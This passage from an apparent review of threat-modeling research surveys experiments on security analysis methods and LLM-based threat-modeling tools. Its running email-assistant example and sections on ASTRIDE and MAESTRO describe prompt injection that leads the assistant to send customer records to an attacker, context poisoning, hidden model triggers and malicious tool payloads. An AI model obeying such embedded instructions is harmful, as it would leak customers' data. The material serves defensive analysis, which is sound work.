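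*An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2013) compared CORAS with SREP, an academic method that uses text and tables. *An experiment on comparing textual vs. visual industrial methods* (Labunets, Paci and colleagues, 2014) compared CORAS with SecRAM, a table-based method from air traffic management. In both experiments, participants analysed a smart electricity grid using both methods, each on different tasks. The thesis gives the results.

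| | 2013 experiment | 2014 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 students in 16 groups | 29 students working alone |
| Text-based method | SREP | SecRAM |
| Tasks | 4 | 2 |
| Threats found | About 50% more with CORAS | About 40% more with SecRAM, counting only good threats |
| Statistically significant | Yes | No |
| Students' preference | Slightly for CORAS | Clearly for CORAS |

The advantage of drawing disappeared when the setting changed. The researchers had changed the text-based method, the number of tasks and whether students worked in groups, so the cause is unclear. SecRAM's catalogues of threats and security controls might help an analyst more than either tables or diagrams do, and Labunets lists the role of catalogues as an open question. The analysis of good threats also used small samples, with only 7 of the 16 groups in 2013 and 13 of the 29 students in 2014.

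Tuma and Mbaka report that a later replication found the visual and textual methods statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and controls people identified. Mbaka and Tuma could not establish such equivalence between the two versions of STRIDE in their test.

Participants' preference for a method was a poor predictor of how many threats they found with it. In 2014, students gave CORAS a median of 4 out of 5 for ease of use and SecRAM a median of 3, although they found no more threats with CORAS. In interviews, they praised CORAS for its clear steps and the overview its diagrams gave. Tables may still be better for people who read the finished analysis. In *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, 61 professionals with an average of nine years of experience answered questions about completed risk models, and their answers were most accurate and complete when the model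 was a table.

In an earlier pilot with 36 professionals and 13 students, some groups decided that their assigned method was not working and used one they already knew. This problem can affect any comparison of methods, because a count of threats does not show whether participants used the assigned method. Labunets also warns that practitioners who recognise a scenario may hand in security controls from past jobs without applying any method. She and her colleagues therefore required later participants to explain how the method had led to their results.

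### Three choices in building a tree

These experiments compare averages, but two people using attack trees can get very different results. The notation defines AND and OR, but the analyst chooses the root, how to divide each goal into branches and when to stop. Sonderen (2019), in *A Manual for Attack Trees*, writes that designing a tree requires detailed knowledge of both attack trees and the system. In *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024), 25 participants worked with attack trees that also show defences, which most had never studied. They understood fragments of trees but had more difficulty applying them, even though they rated the notation 4.2 out of 5 on average for ease of use.

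Suppose two analysts each draw an attack tree for the email assistant with the same root, customer records leaving the company. Analyst C asks where the records are. As before, the costs are invented.

- **Customer records leave the company (OR)**
  - From the database: bribe an employee to copy them: $20,000
  - From a backup: steal it: $5,000
  - From a reply on its way to the customer: read the unencrypted email: $2,000

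Analyst D asks who or what could release them.

- **Customer records leave the company (OR)**
  - An employee: bribe one to copy them: $20,000
  - The assistant (AND)
    - Get it to release the records (OR)
      - Write from a customer's forged address: $100
      - Write an email whose text the assistant follows as an instruction: $500
    - Have it send the records to an address that the attacker reads: $10

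Both trees are defensible, and every branch is a real way to get customer records. Each tree contains three attacks, but only the bribe appears in both, so agreement is 1 ÷ (3 + 3 − 1) = 20%. The cheapest attack costs $2,000 in Analyst C's tree and $100 + $10 = $110 in Analyst D's.

The company would also act differently depending on which tree it had. Analyst C would recommend encrypting the replies, which would leave the stolen backup, at $5,000, as the cheapest attack in C's tree, but attackers could still use the forged address for $110. Analyst D would recommend a filter that lets records go only to the customer's address on file. This would block both routes through the assistant and raise the cheapest attack in D's tree to $20,000, but someone could still read an unencrypted reply for $2,000.

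Two analysts who agree on the wording of the root may still be analysing different harms. "Customer records leave the company" could mean one customer's details or the whole database. If it means the whole database, reading a single reply or impersonating a single customer does not achieve the goal, and the cheapest remaining attack costs $5,000 in Analyst C's tree and $510 in Analyst D's.

Dividing the goal by location led Analyst C to backups and email in transit, while dividing it by who or what could release the records led Analyst D to the assistant. *strideSEA* (2025) describes a similar choice in a real analysis. The researchers had already identified 31 threats and decided that a tree with a separate goal for each one would be too complex, so they divided it by STRIDE category, which left only five threats to consider under tampering. An analyst who starts without a list of threats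 has no standard set of branches to follow.

The branches of an attack tree may also depend on which attacker the analyst has in mind. In *Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* (2024), researchers took a published tree for bypassing a network's access control, simulated attackers with different profiles and used software to reconstruct a tree from each attacker's log. The resulting trees were completely different. An analyst who pictures only a careful outsider could similarly leave out what a careless or less capable attacker would try, although no analysts drew the trees in this experiment.

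Analyst C stopped too early, at bribing an employee to copy the database. Asking what else has access to the database would have led to the assistant, and possibly to prompt injection. Stopping early can also hide a cheaper version of an attack that is already in the tree. The $5,000 estimate for stealing a backup might be based on a burglary, but if the company throws away old disks without erasing them, someone could get a backup for $300. Adding an alternative under an OR node can lower the cost of reaching the goal but never raise it, so an analyst who stops too soon will tend to overestimate the cost of an attack.

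### Whether people draw the same tree

No published study appears to have measured how well attack trees agree when several people build them independently for the same system. Opdahl and Sindre could have compared their students' diagrams this way, but they compared the number of threats instead.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with bow-tie diagrams, which place an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with barriers in between. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues had students and experts model the same case. The students covered most of the experts' threats and consequences and found additional ones. They focused on barriers that prevent the event, while experienced professionals gave more weight to limiting the damage. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for cybersecurity requirements*, an earlier paper on the same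 experiment, reports that the students, who were new to security modelling, performed similarly to the experts when the scope was well defined and the system familiar.

These results are encouraging, but they concern overlap between groups, and a group of students can cover most of the experts' threats even if each student covers few of them. A bow-tie diagram also gives everyone the same event to start from, so no one has to choose a root.

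A study of attack trees would need a rule for when two trees count as the same. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) explains that researchers often represent an attack as a set of leaves, the steps at the ends of the branches. By this standard, trees with different shapes can be equivalent. Analyst D could have drawn the forged address and the hidden instruction as two separate AND branches, each with its own $10 step for sending the records to the attacker. The tree would have more nodes but the same attacks and costs.

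Researchers can also compare the shapes of attack trees numerically. *SynAT* (2026) presents software that builds attack trees from online security discussions. It scores the trees with measures including TEDS, which rates how similar two trees are by how many edits turn one into the other. TEDS would register a difference between Analyst D's two versions, although a company would learn the same thing from both. Comparing the sets of attacks instead would show that the two versions agree completely, while Analysts C and D share only one attack in five.

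## Studies of professionals at work

Researchers have compared independent analyses threat by threat for STRIDE, but not for attack trees. They did so with professionals at two vehicle companies. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), two teams at a truck manufacturer analysed a phone app that installs new software on a truck's control units. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in a paper with the same title, extended the study to two teams at a smaller company that develops and tests self-driving systems. Those teams analysed a simulator that feeds artificial sensor data to the component under test.

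### STRIDE and eSTRIDE

At each company, one team used STRIDE per element and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant that some of the researchers had helped invent. A team using STRIDE per element finds threats first and ranks them by risk at the end, so it can spend hours on threats it then discards. A team using eSTRIDE first rates how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each asset matter, then follows the most important assets through the diagram from source to destination. It considers only the threat categories that endanger a highly rated property, and it skips threats that existing protections already address.

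Suppose the company with the email assistant rates the confidentiality of its customer records as high and their integrity and availability as low. An eSTRIDE team would follow the records from the database through the assistant to the reply. It would drop tampering and denial of service, so it would not consider the flood of emails that stops the assistant from answering. It would keep spoofing and elevation of privilege, which can endanger any property, so it could still find prompt injection.

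The teams trained for three hours at the truck manufacturer and five at the second company, then worked over two days. The last column of the table shows the number of correct threats per team member per hour worked.

| Company | Method | People | Hours | Correct threats | High-priority threats among them | Wrong or unclear threats | Correct threats per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
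| Truck manufacturer | STRIDE | 3 | 3.8 | 12 | 4 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Truck manufacturer | eSTRIDE | 4 | 5.2 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Self-driving developer | STRIDE | 3 | 7.0 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Self-driving developer | eSTRIDE | 3 | 5.8 | 32 | 15 | 14 | 1.9 |

The professionals worked at about the same pace as the students in the classroom experiments.

### How much the teams overlapped

At the truck manufacturer, one team documented 27 threats and the other 13. The researchers judged 12 of the first team's threats and all 13 of the second's correct. Only 6 of the 19 distinct correct threats appeared in both reports, an agreement of 32%. At the second company, the teams found 40 and 32 correct threats. They had 14 of the 58 distinct threats in common, an agreement of 24%. Both figures are close to the median of 27% that Sauro found for usability evaluators.

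Tuma and colleagues treated two threats as the same only if they matched in location, STRIDE category and description. All four teams discussed terminology, especially how spoofing differs from tampering and repudiation, so they may have put some of the same threats in different categories. This would make agreement look lower than it was.

Some of the disagreement came from the methods. The STRIDE team at the truck manufacturer found six correct threats that the eSTRIDE team did not report. The eSTRIDE team had skipped three of them, as its method required, and had decided that attacks were not feasible for the other three. The STRIDE team, in turn, missed four high-priority threats because it could not think of an attack. In one case it wrote, "Repudiation is not a problem." Two teams using the same method might have agreed more, but neither company had two such teams.

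The researchers had no reference list, so they could not measure recall, but the overlap between the two teams' findings at each company allows a rough estimate of how many threats both missed. At the truck manufacturer, the eSTRIDE team found half of the STRIDE team's correct threats (6 of 12). If it also found half of all the threats in the system, the 13 threats it found imply a total of 26. The two teams together found 19, so both would have missed 7. The same calculation for the second company gives a total of about 91, of which the teams together found 58. Each of the four teams would then have found between 35% and 50% of the threats, which is similar to the students' average recall.

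Like the calculation for several teams in Leuven, the estimate assumes that teams find threats independently. If some threats are easier for every team to find, the estimate is too low. The eSTRIDE teams also deliberately skipped low-priority threats, which would have the opposite effect.

### Twice as many high-priority threats

At both companies, the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team, while the two teams found about the same number of correct threats per hour overall. Tuma and colleagues present this as the study's main result.

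At the truck manufacturer, however, the eSTRIDE team had a fourth member, a trainee, and worked 80 minutes longer. It found 0.39 high-priority threats per person-hour, only slightly more than the STRIDE team's 0.35. The comparison at the second company is better evidence because the teams were the same size and the eSTRIDE team finished sooner. That team found 0.87 high-priority threats per person-hour, compared with 0.29 for the STRIDE team.

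Each method had only one team per company, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. In Leuven, teams using the same method differed from one another far more than these teams did. Tuma and colleagues say team dynamics were the most important factor they could not control. They also acknowledge that the eSTRIDE team might have tried harder because it knew its method was new.

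The researchers also decided which threats were correct and which had high priority. Tuma scored the reports and discussed the uncertain cases with experts from the companies, who never argued that a threat marked as wrong was real. These discussions were a useful check on the threats marked as wrong, but they did not show whether both teams had missed high-priority threats.

At the second company, the eSTRIDE team started with the most valuable assets but still missed two of the six high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found.

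### Unclear and repeated threats

The 15 threats in the top row of the table were too vague to judge. For example, the STRIDE team wrote, "The phone can be hacked," without saying how, while the eSTRIDE team described a workable attack for the same threat. In 2019, the researchers left such threats out of the calculation, which gave the STRIDE team a precision of 100%. In 2021, they counted the vague threats as wrong, which lowered the precision of the same report to 44% (12 of 27).

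At the second company, duplicates made up 6 of the 12 wrong threats in the STRIDE team's report and 12 of the 14 in the eSTRIDE team's. With duplicates counted as wrong, the STRIDE team's precision was 77% and the eSTRIDE team's was 70%. Excluding duplicates raises these figures to 87% and 94%, which puts the eSTRIDE team ahead. Tuma and Scandariato ignored duplicates in their classroom experiment, so its precision figures aren't comparable with these.

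### What experience changed

Six of the seven participants at the truck manufacturer had security training or considered themselves experts, but five of the seven said they had never taken part in a threat analysis session. Nearly everyone at the second company was a novice.

The novices found correct threats about twice as fast as the professionals. Tuma and colleagues attribute this partly to the novices spending less time considering whether an attack was feasible. The novices also analysed a different system, with larger diagrams and longer sessions, so the comparison does not show that novices are more productive.

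Experience more clearly affected the kinds of threat people reported. Like the students, the novices mostly reported tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They reported no threats in the elevation of privilege category, which includes prompt injection. The more experienced teams dismissed many threats inside the system's trust boundaries as infeasible. The researchers suggest that analysts start at the boundary and work inward, since many high-priority threats lay near it. In a system with an AI agent, analysts following that order would examine the agent last, even though it can already reach the company's data and tools.

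The novices were also worse at rating threats. The researchers agreed with 73% of the priorities that the STRIDE team at the truck manufacturer assigned, but with only 32% of those assigned at the second company, where the team often rated threats too high.

### Threats that attackers later attempted

The vehicle studies counted a threat as correct if experts found it convincing. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) also looked at what happened after the threat modeling. They introduced threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. Of the agency's 67 employees, 25 completed the study, and none of them had used a threat modeling method before.

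The method was Center of Gravity, which comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. The analyst states an objective, lists the assets that support it and picks the one that all the others depend on, called the center of gravity. The analyst then works out what this asset does, what it requires to do that and how each of those requirements could fail. For each failure, the analyst asks what could cause it and plans a defence. The cause can be an attacker, an accident or a poorly trained user, so an analyst could also name an AI agent as a threat source, although no step specifically prompts for one.

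Participants had an hour of training and then spent an average of 37 minutes applying the method to their own jobs. Two senior leaders of the agency jointly rated the anonymised results. They accepted 22 of the 25 centers of gravity, all 25 sets of vulnerabilities, 23 of the 25 sets of threats and 24 of the 25 defence plans. They also rejected a fictitious entry that the researchers had added, so they were not approving everything.

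The standard was lenient, however. A result counted as accurate if the leaders thought it at least "somewhat likely" to be right, and 12 of the 25 sets of vulnerabilities received only that rating. The leaders rated the results together, so the study doesn't show whether their separate ratings would have agreed.

The center of gravity that participants chose varied with their jobs. Of the 18 technicians, 16 chose a security tool such as a firewall, while four of the six people in support roles chose things like relationships, funding or policies. Choosing a center of gravity resembles choosing the root of an attack tree. Stevens and colleagues could not measure agreement on threats because participants analyzed different jobs.

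Of the 147 measures in the 25 plans, participants described 33% as new, 31% as improvements to existing defences and 36% as already in place. The agency began implementing some of the plans within a week. Over 120 days, the new defences blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. The agency also fixed three previously unknown vulnerabilities in public web servers. It had put the defences in places where it previously had none, so they probably produced these results.

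This is the closest evidence that threats on an analyst's list were real, because attackers attempted some of them. But the figure of 541 counts attempts, and a single listed threat could account for hundreds, so it cannot measure precision. The study is even less able to measure recall, because its data came only from the defences that participants had recommended and from incident reports about those defences. An attack that nobody had foreseen would have gone through another part of the system and would not have appeared in the data.

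The study also had no comparison group. Stevens and colleagues explain that they could not run a controlled experiment in an organisation busy defending a city. Experienced employees might have thought of many of the same improvements if someone had simply given them an hour to consider what could go wrong.

### How organisations decide that an analysis is good enough

Verreydt and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large Dutch organisations about threat modeling in ordinary practice. STRIDE was the most common method, but teams used it loosely and did not necessarily go through its lookup table for each element. Several specialists thought the choice of method mattered little as long as people thought about security. The classroom experiments may therefore have tested a more systematic procedure than many companies use.

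The organisations generally had no strict criteria for when an analysis was finished. A session usually ended when nobody could think of another threat or when the team had covered every element. Neither is a reliable sign that the analysis is complete. The students in Leuven also covered their diagrams, but most missed the majority of the threats on the list.

Architectural documentation was rarely up to date, so teams spent the beginning of a session working out how the system was designed. Most applications had only one session, although the specialists agreed that teams should repeat the analysis periodically. A company that connected its email assistant to a payment system a month after the session would be relying on an outdated analysis.

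The specialists found it hard to answer the Threat Modeling Manifesto's fourth question, which is whether the team did a good enough job. One described the value of threat modeling as "an article of faith". Another suggested checking the threat model for missed problems and wrong assumptions by using penetration tests, in which testers attack the finished system.

Such a comparison would be informative only if the testers worked independently. The specialists described the threat model as a good basis for planning a penetration test, but testers who start from it are less likely to look for what it leaves out. The interviewed organisations mainly used the tests to verify that teams had implemented their defences. The tests often turned up known problems that nobody had fixed, because the organisations usually left it to each team to follow up on threats.

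The specialists reported some successes, including a case in which they believed that threat modeling during a purchase had later prevented a ransomware attack. But they rarely mentioned such cases, and more often valued threat modeling for making developers aware of security. A team can gain that benefit even if its list of threats is far from complete.

These organisations probably take threat modeling more seriously than most. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts, most interviewees actively promoted threat modeling at work, and none of the organisations had tried it and given up. Weak checking is also a wider problem. Adamov and colleagues cite systematic reviews which found that, in general, there is still limited assurance that threat modeling results are valid.

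### Telling real threats from fabricated ones

Security experts are scarce, so Tuma and colleagues suggest that companies could have less experienced staff find the threats and pay an expert to check the list. This would work only if the expert can tell real threats from unreal ones. Experiments on this skill have so far used students, so they measure how well novices do it.

In the pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, each of the 41 students judged ten real and ten fabricated threats. Half of the threats concerned changing code on GitHub, and half concerned deploying software on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group had a data flow diagram, one had to ask GPT-3.5 for advice, one had both aids, and one had neither. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-3.5 with far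 more capable models.

| Help | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Fabricated threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 72% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Advice from the model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 74% |
| Diagram and advice | 8.1 | 7.4 | 54% |

The last column, calculated from the group averages, shows how often students correctly accepted a real threat or rejected a fabricated one. A student who accepted all 20 threats without reading them would score 50%, and the students with both kinds of help did little better.

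Advice from the model seems mainly to have made students accept more threats, both real and fabricated. Among students without a diagram, those with advice accepted an average of 14.1 of the 20 threats, compared with 10.5 for those without advice. The difference was made up of two more real threats and 1.6 more fabricated ones. Every student with access to the model took its first answer, and most students were new to security. People who knew enough to question the answer, or who had a better model, might have gained more from the advice.

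The groups with a diagram recognised fewer real threats than the groups without one (p = 0.048), but the researchers did not consider this a major difference. With about ten students in each group and several comparisons, the result is at most weak evidence that the diagram made threats harder to recognise.

The plan was to repeat the experiment with professionals, but the one Mbaka and colleagues published in 2025 again used students. Those who also had a sequence diagram thought the data flow diagram was more useful, even though it made no significant difference to their judgements. Companies that ask staff which materials help them could therefore get a misleading answer.

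The result applies only to checking a list someone else has written. A diagram may still help people find threats themselves. The fabricated threats may also differ from the mistakes reviewers see at work. The researchers wrote them to be wrong, whereas many of the wrong or unclear threats at the vehicle companies were vague or repeated, and reviewers need different skills to handle those.

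## Threat models written by language models

Several newer tools use a language model to write the threats. In the experiments on checking a list, researchers wrote them and a language model at most gave advice.

The simplest tools send the model a description of the system and instruct it to act as a security expert and apply STRIDE. For the email assistant, the description would cover the seven elements, the trust boundary and the analyst's assumptions. The model would return a list of threats, each with its element and category. More elaborate tools also supply catalogues of known threats, read the diagram as an image or work out the design from source code.

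Automatic threat lists are older than language models. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool draws threats from a fixed library, so the same diagram always produces the same list. A language model can tailor its descriptions to the system, which *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, lists as one of the qualities of a useful threat description. But its output is usually partly random, so two runs can produce different threats. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness.

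Such tools could still be more consistent than people, because software can check every end point of the template trees every time, which most of the teams in Leuven probably did not do. But every run, and every company using the same model, may miss the same threats, and comparing repeated runs would not expose the omission.

### Labelling a threat and finding one

Research on these tools covers three tasks that are easy to confuse. In labelling, the model receives a threat and names its STRIDE category. Given a description of prompt injection against the email assistant, it might answer "elevation of privilege". In generation, the model receives only a description of the system and must come up with the attack. The hardest task is to generate all the threats that matter, and only tests of this task measure recall. A list of six realistic threats to the email assistant could easily leave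 out prompt injection.

AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, tested how well five models could match threats to STRIDE categories. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Sonar the names of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each. The best model got 72% of the 36 yes-or-no decisions right on average across four kinds of prompt.

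This result is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 of the 36 answers in the published classification used as the answer key are yes. A model that named no categories would have scored 61%. However, some of the errors are debatable. All the models labelled the impersonation of a network component as spoofing, whereas the key lists only information disclosure, apparently because the threat was classified from the point of view of the user whose data leaks. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that their classification may not be the only valid one.

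The models also made many of the same errors. For eavesdropping, nearly every answer named information disclosure but left out spoofing and tampering, which the attacker could then attempt with the captured traffic. Asking a second model would rarely have filled this gap. Examples in the prompt improved the results, but one example was almost the same as a threat in the test and had the same three categories.

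*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight open models on the same six threats. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics card. Those with extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity texts did not consistently do better than general-purpose models. The best of the 52 set-ups used a general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, and identified threat categories with 61% precision and 79% recall.

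The researchers combined precision and recall into a single score and lowered it in proportion to the share of unusable answers. Naming all six categories for every threat would score 56%, and only 8 of the 52 set-ups did better. Unusable answers included invented categories, computer code and explanations that contradicted the label. In one set-up, 70% of the answers were unusable. No model ever indicated that it was unsure. Leading models are far larger than those tested, so these results are weak evidence of how they would perform.

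### Similarity to an expert's list

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) had six language models write threat models for 100 cloud systems and compared them with threat models by security engineers. GPT-4.1 matched 98.7% of the STRIDE categories in the engineers' threat models, but only about 50% of the attack techniques, taken from the public MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and 39% of the types of software weakness. STRIDE has only six categories, so almost any long list of threats will include them all. An analysis of the email assistant could include tampering but miss the employee who alters records.

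Other researchers compare the text of the threats. Grofsky (2025) developed AegisShield, a tool that gives an OpenAI model current vulnerability reports and prompts it to write threats. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 expert-written threats from 15 case studies. To measure similarity, Grofsky converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how close the lists were. The generated threats were significantly similar to the experts' and easier to read, and AegisShield matched 85.4% of them to an ATT&CK technique.

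This kind of similarity is weak evidence of recall. Suppose a tool writes 30 threats to the email assistant, all variations on a thief copying a backup. Each would closely resemble an entry on the experts' list, so average similarity would be high, but the tool would have found only one of the ten threats. AegisShield generated more than 30 threats for every expert threat, so it had many chances at a close match. Similar sentences can also describe different threats. For example, "someone reads an unencrypted reply" is information disclosure, while "someone alters an unencrypted reply" is tampering.

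Munshi and colleagues found that one model can score higher than another on similarity but lower on recall. When the models had only the code that defines each system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's threat models were closer in meaning to the engineers' than GPT-4.1's were (0.80 against 0.75, where 1 is identical). But Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched fewer of the engineers' attack techniques (36% against 44%) and weakness types (24% against 37%).

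*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti et al., 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with four sets of threats representing the work of novices and experts, using text similarity to match generated threats to human ones. The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, especially on expert-level threats. This is a serious weakness for a company that uses such a tool for lack of an expert. The choice of prompt affected the results about as much as the choice of model.

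### Attack trees from source code

In *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads an application's source code, summarises its components and data flows, lists threats and builds attack trees from them. After each stage, ordinary software checks the form of the output, for example whether each threat refers to a component in the summary. A smaller language model then matches each step of a tree to an ATT&CK technique, and Claude suggests countermeasures.

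The researchers ran the system on seven cloud applications, including a chatbot. Three language model raters scored the results, and a fourth could lower their scores but not raise them. On a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good, the threats averaged 0.63, the trees 0.64 and the countermeasures 0.68. The matches to ATT&CK techniques scored only 0.29.

The raters judged completeness, among other criteria, without a reference list of threats. Raters built on a model similar to Claude may miss the same threats that Claude does, a limitation that Leo and colleagues acknowledge. The tool also wrote exactly 12 threats for every application, from a travel booking service to a factory system, which suggests that it fixed the number regardless of each application's risks.

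Leo and colleagues also asked the same model to produce everything in a single request instead of in stages. Its threats scored higher (0.71) and the average cost fell from $7.78 to $1.33 per application, but the trees for each application had 87 steps in total instead of 240, and their depth varied much more from one application to another. The larger trees produced in stages may contain more attacks, or they may divide the same attacks into more steps.

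### ASTRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool designed for systems with AI agents. The tool adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A for AI agent-specific attacks. This category includes prompt injection, context poisoning (planting misleading material in what the agent remembers or consults), unsafe tool use and reasoning subversion (manipulating how the agent reaches a decision).

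Unlike ordinary STRIDE, the new category names prompt injection as a threat for analysts to consider. It also treats the agent itself as a source of threats, though only to a small extent. Most of the examples involve someone manipulating the agent, but unsafe use of tools could include an assistant sending records to the wrong customer with no attacker involved.

Bandara and colleagues trained three image-reading models, Llama-Vision, Pix2Struct and Qwen2-VL, on about 1,200 automatically generated records, each pairing a diagram with its components, threats and countermeasures. The user submits an image of a data flow diagram or a similar drawing, and each model lists threats with the affected component, the severity and a countermeasure. OpenAI's gpt-oss then merges the lists into a final threat model.

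Using three models should help when one misses a threat. But all three were trained on the same artificial records, so they may well miss the same threats. The published prompt for gpt-oss contains the three lists but not the diagram, so gpt-oss can settle disagreements but has little basis for adding a threat that all three missed.

The researchers mainly evaluated how well the models learned the training records. The models' error was consistently higher on records held back from training, which the researchers recognise as a sign of overfitting, or learning the examples too closely. In one example, Llama-Vision found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, and afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe use of tools. In the final example, gpt-oss merged several lists.

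Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate. They set aside a sixth of their records for testing but report neither precision nor recall. They also did not run the tool both with and without the new category, so the effect of adding it is unknown.

### Known vulnerabilities

Adamov and colleagues provide better evidence on recall by comparing their tool, ThreMoLIA, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool on two deliberately insecure applications. ThreMoLIA gives GPT-5 a diagram and description of the system, and catalogues of ordinary and AI-specific threats.

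| Application | Tool and input | Known vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud application | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| Cloud application | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| Bank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 |
| Bank | ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 of 63 |
| Bank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 |
| Bank | ThreMoLIA, both documented set-ups combined | 58 of 63 |
| Bank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

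The best ThreMoLIA set-ups found all ten vulnerabilities in the bank's AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool found none of them. This is encouraging for systems like the email assistant, although Adamov and colleagues were testing their own tool and did not count false positives. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have learned about their vulnerabilities in training. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk.

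OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models than GPT-5, but there are few tests of those models on threat modeling. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack reviews a threat model from a news article about prompts for GPT-5.4 and calls it bad but credible enough to convince a non-expert. This is one expert's opinion of one output. Shostack objects partly because the analysis starts with assets and attackers, but the eSTRIDE teams also started with assets and found more high-priority threats.

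### Running the same tool again

Adamov and colleagues combined three runs for each set-up and did not report how much the runs differed. However, their totals show how far the two documented set-ups for the bank overlapped. The set-ups found 54 and 52 of the known vulnerabilities, and 58 between them, so both found 48, an agreement of 83% (48 ÷ 58). The professional teams at the vehicle companies had agreements of 24% and 32%. The comparison favours the tool, because combining runs evens out random differences and the count includes only known vulnerabilities.

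The two set-ups also missed 5 of the same vulnerabilities. One missed 9 in total and the other 11, so if their omissions had been independent, the expected overlap would have been only 1.6 (9 × 11 ÷ 63). The numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if a model tends to repeat its omissions.

No published study appears to have run one tool repeatedly on the same system and reported how many threats recurred. Pourhanifeh and colleagues ran each labelling task ten times and found that the smallest models' answers often changed between runs, while the best 8-billion-parameter set-ups were more stable. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested whether models could find a known vulnerability in the code of web plugins, running the same prompt three times. No model gave consistent results across all three runs, though Gemini came close. Generating threats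 leaves more room for variation than either task, because the model also has to select what to look for.

Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest a second time, completing six of the seven applications, but only to record its cost and running time. Comparing the threats from the two runs would show how much the runs agree.

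## Methods adapted for AI agents and tests of their coverage

Some tools that write threat models draw on catalogues of AI-specific threats. Security organisations and researchers have also adapted manual methods by adding checklists, more parts of the system to examine, or new meanings for the STRIDE categories. Most tests of these adaptations measure coverage on a single system.

### What the adaptations add

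*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced the MAESTRO method, which divides a system with AI agents into seven layers. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but argues that it does not cover problems such as poisoned training data, unpredictable decisions and interactions between agents. The table applies the layers to the email assistant.

| Layer | In the email assistant | One of the listed threats |
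|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers and their requests | Someone manipulates an agent into misusing its tools |
| 6. Security and compliance | Rules on access to the database | An attacker evades an AI agent that does security work |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Nothing, since the assistant keeps no log of its queries | An attacker falsifies monitoring data |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server that runs the assistant | Malicious code in the software package installed there |
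| 3. Agent frameworks | Code that connects the model to the database | A compromised software library |
| 2. Data operations | The customer database | Someone alters stored data |
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |

The analyst assigns the parts of the system to layers and goes through each layer's list of threats. The seven lists have between 6 and 13 threats each, 50 in total. Next, the analyst looks for attacks that cross layers. For example, an attacker could break into the server, plant false data in the agent's data store and so corrupt the model at its next update. The analyst then rates the threats, plans countermeasures and keeps the threat model up to date.

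For the email assistant, MAESTRO's main advantage is that it lists threats separately for the model, the code around it and the server, which STRIDE treats as one process. Its fifth layer would also draw attention to the missing log. However, none of the seven lists names prompt injection, which appears only later in the article, as an example of a threat to chatbots. An analyst could get to it from "agent goal manipulation" in layer 7 but, as with STRIDE, only if they already knew about the attack. Huang reports no test of the method.

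OWASP publishes two lists that analysts can use as reminders alongside a diagram. The Top 10 for LLM Applications includes prompt injection and excessive agency (giving a model too much freedom to act). The Top 10 for Agentic Applications begins with agent goal hijacking. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *MCPThreatHive* that both lists are too abstract to deal with attacks that depend on a combination of tools. For example, a weather service might return text containing a malicious payload, and the agent might then save it to disk with a file-writing tool. An analyst who checked each tool separately might find nothing wrong with either.

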